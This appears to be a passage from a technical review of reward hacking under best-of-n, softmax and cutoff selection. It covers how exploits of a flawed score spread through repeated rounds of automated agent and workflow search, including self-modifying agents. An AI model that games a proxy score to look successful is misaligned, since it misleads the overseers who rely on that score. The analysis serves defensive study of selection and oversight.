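Tuning β on a pool that lacks rare exploits, as most small pools do, is dangerous because it sets β too high. Suppose a designer sets a budget of 0.431 nats, the divergence at β = 1 in the running example, and tunes β on a pool with the three ordinary types in their usual proportions but no exploits. The result is β = 1.30. At that setting the true divergence is 1.07 nats, and exact softmax selection picks an exploit 17% of the time, instead of the 6% at β = 1.

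Softmax over percentiles avoids the problem, since its divergence does not depend on the scores. Khalaf and colleagues derive the formula

KL(Q‖P) = β/(1 − exp(−β)) − 1 − log((exp(β) − 1)/β).

| β | Mean percentile | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Cutoff with the same KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58th | 1.6 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 2 | 66th | 2.3 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 5 | 81st | 5.0 | 0.65 | 52% |
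| 10 | 90th | 10 | 1.30 | 27% |
| 20 | 95th | 20 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 100 | 99th | 100 | 3.61 | 2.7% |

For large β the divergence is close to log β − 1, and the cutoff with the same divergence is at about 2.7/β.

The designer still has to choose how many nats to allow. They could derive the number from a tolerance for exploits, but a KL budget must be very small to guarantee anything useful. If exploits have probability 0.1% under P, the budget can be no more than 0.148 nats to keep their share below 5% for every possible score. With normally distributed scores, softmax selection on that budget raises the mean by 0.54 standard deviations. A 2% cutoff gives the same guarantee and raises the mean by 2.42 standard deviations.

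### Tuning against the true value

If the team can measure the true value of some candidates, it can look for the setting that maximises it. Khalaf and colleagues analyse this for scores converted to percentiles. Let v(u) be the average true value of candidates at percentile u. By the covariance formula for softmax selection,

dE_Q[v]/dβ = Cov_Q(v, u).

The best setting, which they call the hacking threshold, is where this covariance falls to zero.

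The search would be easy if the mean true value had only one turning point, but it can have more. Suppose that v(u) is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The mean true value is 0.30 at β = 0, 0.35 at β = 2, 0.05 at β = 50 and 0.63 at β = 1,000, so it turns twice. This contradicts Khalaf and colleagues' claim to have proved that there is only one turning point for every bounded true value. Their proof applies a classical theorem about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that changes with β. The theorem does support a narrower result for best-of-n and for softmax over percentiles. If v(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, the mean true value has at most one turning point, which is a maximum. The running example meets this condition, since the true values in order of score are 0, 1, 2 and −10.

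If the true value has at most one turning point as selection sharpens, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues tell these patterns apart by the slope of v(u) at the lowest and highest percentiles. The slope at the highest percentiles determines what happens under very sharp selection. But selection starts from P, so the initial direction depends on the covariance of v and u over all candidates, not just those at the lowest percentiles. A random sample of labelled candidates is enough to check the initial direction.

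Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of candidates with both scores and true values and converts the scores to percentiles. At a trial setting, it weights the labelled candidates to estimate the derivative of the mean true value, then adjusts the setting by a standard root-finding method until the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫₀¹ v(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

and the algorithm rounds n to the nearest whole number. For soft best-of-n, the covariance of v and u within a pool must be zero on average over many simulated pools. Khalaf and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't cover this last case and that the calculation can be numerically unstable. A zero can also mark a minimum, so it is worth checking that the true value there exceeds the mean under P.

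The same labels can tune a cutoff with less work. Differentiating the average of v over the top fraction q gives

dE_Q[v]/dq = (v(1 − q) − E_Q[v])/q.

Loosening the cutoff helps as long as the candidates at the threshold are better than the average of those above it. A team can sort its labelled candidates by score, compute the running average of their true values from the top down, and choose the q at which the average is highest.

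Either method needs more labels than it may appear to, because sharp selection relies on the few labels near the top. For softmax over percentiles, n random labels have an effective sample size of about 2n/β, so at β = 20, 200 labels have an effective sample size of about 20. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting labels from a stronger model or a reward model too expensive for routine use, as a one-time calibration. Scoring is usually much cheaper than labelling, so a team can do better than random labelling by scoring many draws, labelling mainly the high scorers, and weighting each label by the share of P it represents. In the running example, the top 100 of 20,000 draws would include about 20 exploits, while 100 random draws would probably include none.

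### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a rule with one continuous setting. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, draws that many candidates from P and takes the best. The best of them falls below percentile u with probability u · exp(−μ(1 − u)), and differentiating gives the density ratio

(1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

Apart from the slowly changing factor 1 + μu, this has the same form as softmax over percentiles. When the two have the same mean percentile, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats.

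The gain in precision is small, because ordinary best-of-n is already within about 0.023 nats of softmax over percentiles. The practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any value, so the average number of draws can fall between one and two, while n must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson is near-optimal only when percentiles serve as the scores. Its largest density ratio is 1 + μ, so it can't match softmax selection on raw scores when that would make a rare high scorer 60 times as likely, as in the running example.

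### Experiments with language models

To test tuning under a known flaw, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a reward model's rating as the true value. Each summary's score equaled that rating, except at the top of the range, where the score fell as the true value rose. The flaw affected between 5% and 20% of summaries. They measured how often the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. With best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, performance rose and then fell as the number of draws increased, and HedgeTune found the peak. When the flaw affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at the best temperature outperformed best-of-n by about 10% for pools of about 50 or more.

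The second experiment used errors that arose from training. The researchers took a 1.4-billion-parameter model's answers to 800 prompts, 12,600 per prompt, and again treated an established reward model's ratings as the true value. They trained much smaller reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of the established model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels randomized in some runs, and selected answers using the smaller models' scores. All the patterns except steady improvement were prominent. In some runs the true value rose and then fell. In others it fell from the start, so the best choice was to leave P unchanged. In a few it fell and recovered only with very large pools.

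Where the true value under best-of-n rose and then fell as the pool grew, soft best-of-n at a tuned temperature reached about the same peak and then stayed almost level. A team that can tune n therefore uses fewer draws and would gain little by tuning the temperature instead.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

Khattar and colleagues studied a simulated robot controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A separate scoring simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the selected movement before choosing again. The researchers left the robot and its world unchanged but corrupted the scoring simulator, either by adding noise of about ten centimetres to predicted object positions, by making its arm respond too weakly, or by making its arm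 respond too strongly. They ran 60 cases ten times each and counted the episodes that completed the task without breaking a safety constraint.

With no selection, 43.8% of episodes were safe completions and 10.3% broke a constraint. Best-of-75 with an accurate simulator raised safe completions to 49.8% and reduced violations to 4.5%. Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-75 with β values of 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table shows the setting they single out for each error, with safe completions first and violations second.

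| Error in the scoring | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (β = 2) |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (β = 16) |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (β = 8) |

At β = 0.5, most of the gain over no selection disappeared. No single β was best for both measures under every error, even though the researchers had put the scores on a common scale. A team that doesn't know which error its simulator has can't tell from these results which β to use.

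The improvements are also uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, and the rise from 47.8% to 52.2% is about one and a half standard errors, before correcting for the choice among four settings. Two of the tuned results exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 reached with an accurate simulator, so either chance contributed or softmax selection also compensated for a flaw in the score, which covers only the next five control steps.

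Khattar and colleagues also found a kind of error that adjusting the safety threshold would not remove. At saved decisions with noisy positions, they kept only the movements that the simulator predicted to be safe and chose the one with the most progress. Unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates.

### Calibrating the score and its sharpness together

Wang and colleagues fit the weights on all available scores at once. Their algorithm draws a pool of answers to each question in a set with known solutions. It then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to maximise the average true value of the answer that soft best-of-n selects. The overall size of the weights acts as β. If the combined score always ranks a right answer first, the best size is infinite, so the algorithm can include a small penalty on large weights.

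Besides the multiple-choice experiment with an artificial scorer, they tested it on school mathematics. One language model wrote up to 200 answers per question. Four models, including the one that wrote the answers, scored each answer by the average log probability they gave its words. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 1,119 others. The table shows accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers. The last column shows the best of several uncalibrated versions of best-of-n.

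| Model that writes the answers | Random answer | Calibrated softmax | Calibrated top score | Best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Calibration gave Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, the largest weight in every case, so much of the improvement for the weaker models probably comes from having a stronger model score their answers. Taking the top calibrated score also beat a softmax draw for all four. When the score has no serious exploits, randomising only lowers accuracy, and the labels help mainly by improving the score.

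Calibrated weights don't always transfer to new tasks. Khattar and colleagues used the same approach to reweight safety and progress. For each error in the arm's response, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. When the simulated arm was too strong, safe completions rose from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it was too weak, they fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the researchers fitted and tested on the same 60 cases, and the fitted weight on safety was zero. Safe completions rose by about two points, but violations also rose, from 51 to 55 in 600 episodes. The researchers had also fitted the weights for a mild softmax but tested them with selection 16 times as sharp, so the weights were not the best ones for that rule.

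### Which setting tolerates mistakes

The table compares the rules on the running example. It gives each rule's mean true value at its best setting, at a setting half as sharp, and at a setting twice as sharp. For the cutoff, twice as sharp means half the q.

| Rule | Best setting | Half as sharp | At the best setting | Twice as sharp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax on scores | β = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.16 |
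| Softmax on percentiles | β = 21 | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.49 |
| Cutoff | q = 10% | 1.44 | 1.88 | 1.76 |

An error of a factor of two makes softmax selection on raw scores worse than an unfiltered draw from P, while the two rank-based rules lose at most a quarter of their value. Most of this difference comes from the exploit's extreme score. If exploits scored 2.1 instead of 5, softmax selection on raw scores could reach 1.78, and the results for the other two rules would not change.

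None of the studies cited here tunes q and β on the same task. Carey varied q but did not test softmax selection. Khalaf, Wang, Khattar and their colleagues tuned β or the weights on the scores but did not test a quantile cutoff. Tuning both would take little work wherever a large pool already has both scores and true values, such as the 12,600 answers per prompt that Khalaf and colleagues used, because the same data can be reused for every q and every β.

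## Repeated selection and the search over AI pipeline designs

A program that searches for AI configurations selects many times. In each round, it picks from the candidates found so far, modifies its picks and scores the results. The output of one round becomes the reference distribution for the next, so even mild selection adds up quickly.

### How rounds combine

Suppose first that nothing changes the candidates between rounds. One round of softmax selection turns P(x) into a distribution proportional to P(x) · exp(βr(x)), and a second round multiplies by the same factor again:

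Q₂(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(βr(x)) · exp(βr(x)) = P(x) · exp(2βr(x)).

Inverse temperatures add across rounds, so T rounds of selection at β are equivalent to one round at Tβ. In the running example with β = 1, exploits have a 6% share after one round, 71% after two, and 98.5% after three.

Adding up the divergences between consecutive rounds can greatly underestimate the total divergence from P. The distribution after the first round is 0.43 nats from P, and the distribution after the second is 1.48 nats from the first. These sum to 1.91 nats, but the second distribution is 4.59 nats from P. For normally distributed scores, each round moves the distribution β²σ²/2 nats from the previous one, while T rounds move it T²β²σ²/2 nats from P. Ten rounds of 0.02 nats each therefore produce a divergence of 2 nats, rather than their sum of 0.2. Developers who train a language model in several stages face the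 same problem if each stage's KL penalty measures divergence only from the previous stage's model.

Taking the top 10% of the top 10% leaves the top 1%. In general, if each round keeps the top fraction q, the bound on hidden costs weakens from 1/q after one round to (1/q)^T after T rounds. With a 10% cutoff in the running example, exploits make up 1% of the selected candidates after one round, 10% after two and 100% after three.

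Real searches edit candidates between rounds, and then the exponents no longer add exactly. Edits that break exploits slow their spread but may not stop it. Suppose all other candidates are good and edits leave them intact. At β = 1, each round of selection multiplies the odds of an exploit against a good candidate by e³, or about 20, so exploits keep spreading unless edits break more than 95% of them between rounds. If an exploit is in code that edits rarely touch, nearly all of the candidate's descendants would inherit it.

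### Keeping the original reference

Repeated selection does no harm if every round penalises divergence from the original P. The distribution that maximises E_Q[r] − λ KL(Q‖P) is then the same whatever distribution the round starts from. A selector that draws candidates from the current distribution Q_t can reach it by weighting each candidate x by exp(r(x)/λ) · P(x)/Q_t(x). Once Q_t is the softmax distribution Q*, all the weights are equal and further rounds change nothing.

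A designer who wants gradual steps can charge for both kinds of departure, with a price λ₀ for divergence from P and a price λ₁ for divergence from the previous round. The solution in each round is again a softmax distribution relative to P, with inverse temperature

β_{t+1} = (1 + λ₁β_t)/(λ₀ + λ₁).

When λ₀ and λ₁ are both 1, β goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1/λ₀ = 1, and the exploit's share never exceeds 6%. This limit depends only on λ₀, while λ₁ affects how fast β approaches it. If λ₀ is zero, β grows by 1/λ₁ every round without limit.

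If the number of rounds is known in advance, the designer can also divide the total among them. Five rounds that each keep the top 63% have the same guarantee as one round that keeps the top 10%, and five rounds at β/5 are equivalent to one round at β.

### Candidates made of parts

Suppose that a configuration's score is the average of separate scores for its m parts, and that P draws the parts independently. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the softmax weight then splits into one factor per part:

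exp(r(x)/λ) = exp(r(x₁)/(mλ)) · … · exp(r(xₘ)/(mλ)).

Softmax selection of whole candidates at temperature λ is therefore the same as softmax selection of each part at temperature mλ, where m is the number of parts. With ten parts and λ = 0.05, the temperature for each part is 0.5, because its score has a weight of one tenth in the total.

With a finite number of draws, selecting whole candidates is far less efficient, as in the earlier example with 100 parts. If each of the m parts has a score between 0 and 1, the probability that a whole candidate beats the average by ε is at most exp(−2mε²), so best-of-n needs a pool that grows exponentially with m.

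Soft best-of-n has the same difficulty, although *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the wrong formula for it. If c is the squared coefficient of variation of one part's weight, the squared coefficient of variation for a candidate with m parts is (1 + c)ᵐ − 1. The paper's theorem uses cᵐ instead, which would make long candidates easier to select whenever c is below 1. A pool of one draw is a counterexample, because soft best-of-n then returns P itself, whose divergence from the target grows in proportion to m, while the stated bound shrinks towards zero. The corrected formula still supports the paper's conclusion that the required number of draws grows exponentially with m. With c = 0.1, keeping the bound on the divergence to 0.1 nats takes 16 draws for ten parts and about 131,000 for 100 parts.

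### When parts interact

The parts of an AI system often affect one another, so selecting them separately can give the wrong combination. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that evolve the software around a fixed language model. They isolated two sets of changes from each of eight evolved agents and tested each set alone on the starting agent. Two of the agents had these average success rates.

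| Benchmark | Starting agent | First set only | Second set only | Full evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 69.9% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| Banking | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% |

On the coding tasks, each of the two sets of changes lowered the score by itself, but the full agent, which has both, scored higher than the starting agent. Softmax selection among the four versions, with λ = 2 points and equal prior probabilities, picks the full agent 65% of the time. Selecting each set separately, based on its effect on the starting agent, would include both only 11% of the time. On the banking tasks, separate selection would include both 88% of the time, although the agent with only the first set scored higher than the full agent. The coding result may be partly chance, since the full agent's lead over the starting agent is only about 1.6 standard errors.

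A selector can still work on one part at a time if it scores each option with the other parts in place. Repeating this with softmax probabilities, which is called Gibbs sampling, eventually samples from the exact softmax distribution over whole candidates. In the coding case, once the first set of changes is in place, adding the second raises the score by 3.5 points, which gives odds of 5.8 to 1 in its favour. But the selector must first accept a set that lowers the score slightly, so a search that changed one set at a time and accepted only improvements would never adopt both.

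Interactions between parts also matter for safety. If a selector applies a 10% cutoff to each of three independent parts, expected harm that adds up across the parts rises at most tenfold, but a harm that requires a particular combination can become 1,000 times as likely. If that harm needs three parts that each have a probability of 1% under P, its probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. The same calculation applies to an agent that uses a cutoff for each of three successive decisions.

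### How workflow searches select

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, describe a search over workflows, which are programs that call a language model in several steps. In each of up to 20 rounds, a second language model edits one existing workflow. AFlow picks it from a shortlist of the three best so far and the initial one. With γ for the share of the choice made uniformly at random, workflow i has probability

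Q(i) = γ/n + (1 − γ) · exp(βsᵢ)/Σ exp(βsⱼ),

where n is the length of the shortlist and s is the score. The main text sets β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, while the appendix has these two values the other way round. The definition of s also leaves open whether it is a fraction or a percentage, which makes a large difference. The table applies the main text's settings to four workflows.

| Accuracy of the workflow | 60% | 58% | 55% | 45% (initial) |
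| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability if s is a percentage | 55% | 28% | 12% | 5% |
| Probability if s is a fraction | 25.4% | 25.3% | 25.0% | 24.2% |

If s is a fraction, AFlow chooses almost uniformly from its shortlist. The shortlist is also a cutoff, which becomes stricter as the archive grows during the search. For example, the top three workflows are 15% of an archive of 20. AFlow samples during the search, but for deployment it returns the workflow with the highest average score over five validation runs. *GRAFT* also takes the maximum at the end of its search.

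Several later systems also select candidates probabilistically during search. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reuses AFlow's combination of uniform and score-based selection and the same kind of shortlist. *AutoSynth* (2025), which designs workflows that produce synthetic training data, picks among its top three candidates in proportion to their scores. Scores of 60, 58 and 55 would give probabilities of 35%, 34% and 32%, so this rule is close to uniform as well. *HyEvo* (2026) draws uniformly from an archive or from the search history, so scores have no further effect within either group.

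The selection rule in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) favours high-scoring candidates but makes a candidate less likely to be chosen the more working variants it has already produced. This keeps one successful agent from being the parent of every new agent, though its near-copies still compete as separate candidates. The agents can rewrite their own procedure for making improvements, but the main experiments kept the selection rule fixed.

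Other searches don't randomise by score. Of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared, A-Evolve always modifies the highest-scoring agent, and AHE continues from the newest eligible agent. GEPA samples from agents that achieved the best score on at least one task.

None of these rules penalizes divergence from a fixed reference, and their descriptions report no such divergence. AFlow keeps the initial workflow on the shortlist, which lets the search start again but doesn't limit how far its other branches can go. A team could still measure the effect of selection from its logs. A natural reference is the same search with every parent drawn uniformly from the whole archive. When the archive holds N candidates, a choice with probabilities Q diverges from a uniform one by log N − H(Q), which is 1.91 nats for the first row of probabilities in the table and an archive of 20. Each choice is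 a new random draw given the history so far, so the average divergences of the choices add up to the divergence between the two searches' histories. Returning the top scorer out of 20 adds 3.0 nats. The total is an upper limit on the divergence between the configurations that the two searches return.

Evidence is also mixed on whether the score is a good guide to which candidate to modify. Wang and colleagues took four groups of four evolved agents and had each agent produce three new versions by the same process. They counted the best parent as the one whose new versions improved most on it. On banking tasks, score-based rules would have picked the best parent 17.5% of the time in one group and 8.8% in the other, against 25% for a random choice. On coding tasks, they would have done so 59.5% and 55.7% of the time. Four groups is a small sample, and measuring improvement by subtracting the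 parent's own measured score counts against parents that happened to score too high. Still, a temperature that suits choosing a parent need not suit choosing what to deploy, where a poor choice reaches users instead of just wasting a round.

### Luck on a small benchmark

Suppose that a configuration would complete 60% of all possible tasks and a team tests it on 50. The standard error is

√(0.6 · 0.4/50) = 0.069,

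or about 7 percentage points. At λ = 0.05, a score that is too high by one standard error multiplies the configuration's odds of selection by exp(0.069/0.05) = 4. A real advantage of 7 points would have the same effect, and the selector can't tell the two apart. Testing on 200 tasks halves the standard error and reduces the factor to 2.

Repeated selection makes retesting important. If the search stores the lucky score and uses it in three rounds, the factor grows to 4³ = 64. If it tests the configuration on 50 new tasks in each round, good and bad luck partly cancel, and an error of one standard deviation over the three rounds multiplies the odds by only 11. A real advantage as large as the lucky error still multiplies them by 64. Three rounds with new tasks are equivalent to one round at three times the β, with scores averaged over 150 tasks.

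AFlow runs each workflow five times on the same validation problems, which averages out randomness in the language model's answers but not luck in the choice of problems. If its scores are percentages, β = 0.4 corresponds to a temperature of 2.5 points, and an error of 6.9 points in a workflow's score changes its softmax odds by a factor of 16. The uniform part of the rule limits this effect by capping the probability of any workflow on a shortlist of four at 85%. Zhang and colleagues report results on separate test problems, so luck in validation may lead to a worse choice of workflow but doesn't inflate the reported accuracy.

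A-Evolve is more exposed to lucky scores. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it accepted a new agent only if it scored higher than its parent on 19 or 20 validation tasks, each run once. At a success rate of 30%, the standard error on 20 tasks is 10 percentage points. If the tasks are equally hard and the runs independent, an agent exactly as good as its parent passes this test 43% of the time. Later agents then have to beat its lucky score. A-Evolve's four final agents came from generations 1, 1, 2 and 4 out of 20, and three of them were less reliable than the starting agent over eight runs of the full benchmark.

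Early lucky scores would produce this pattern, but the selection rule can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also built a revised version that still modifies the top scorer and changes only the tie-breaking part of the selection rule. It used equally small validation sets, yet it beat the starting agent in all four cases, by 3.5 to 7.9 points. The main changes were to how the system diagnoses failures and writes its edits. The comparison is rough because there was only one search per case, but it suggests that better proposals, meaning a better P, helped these searches more than a gentler selection rule would have.
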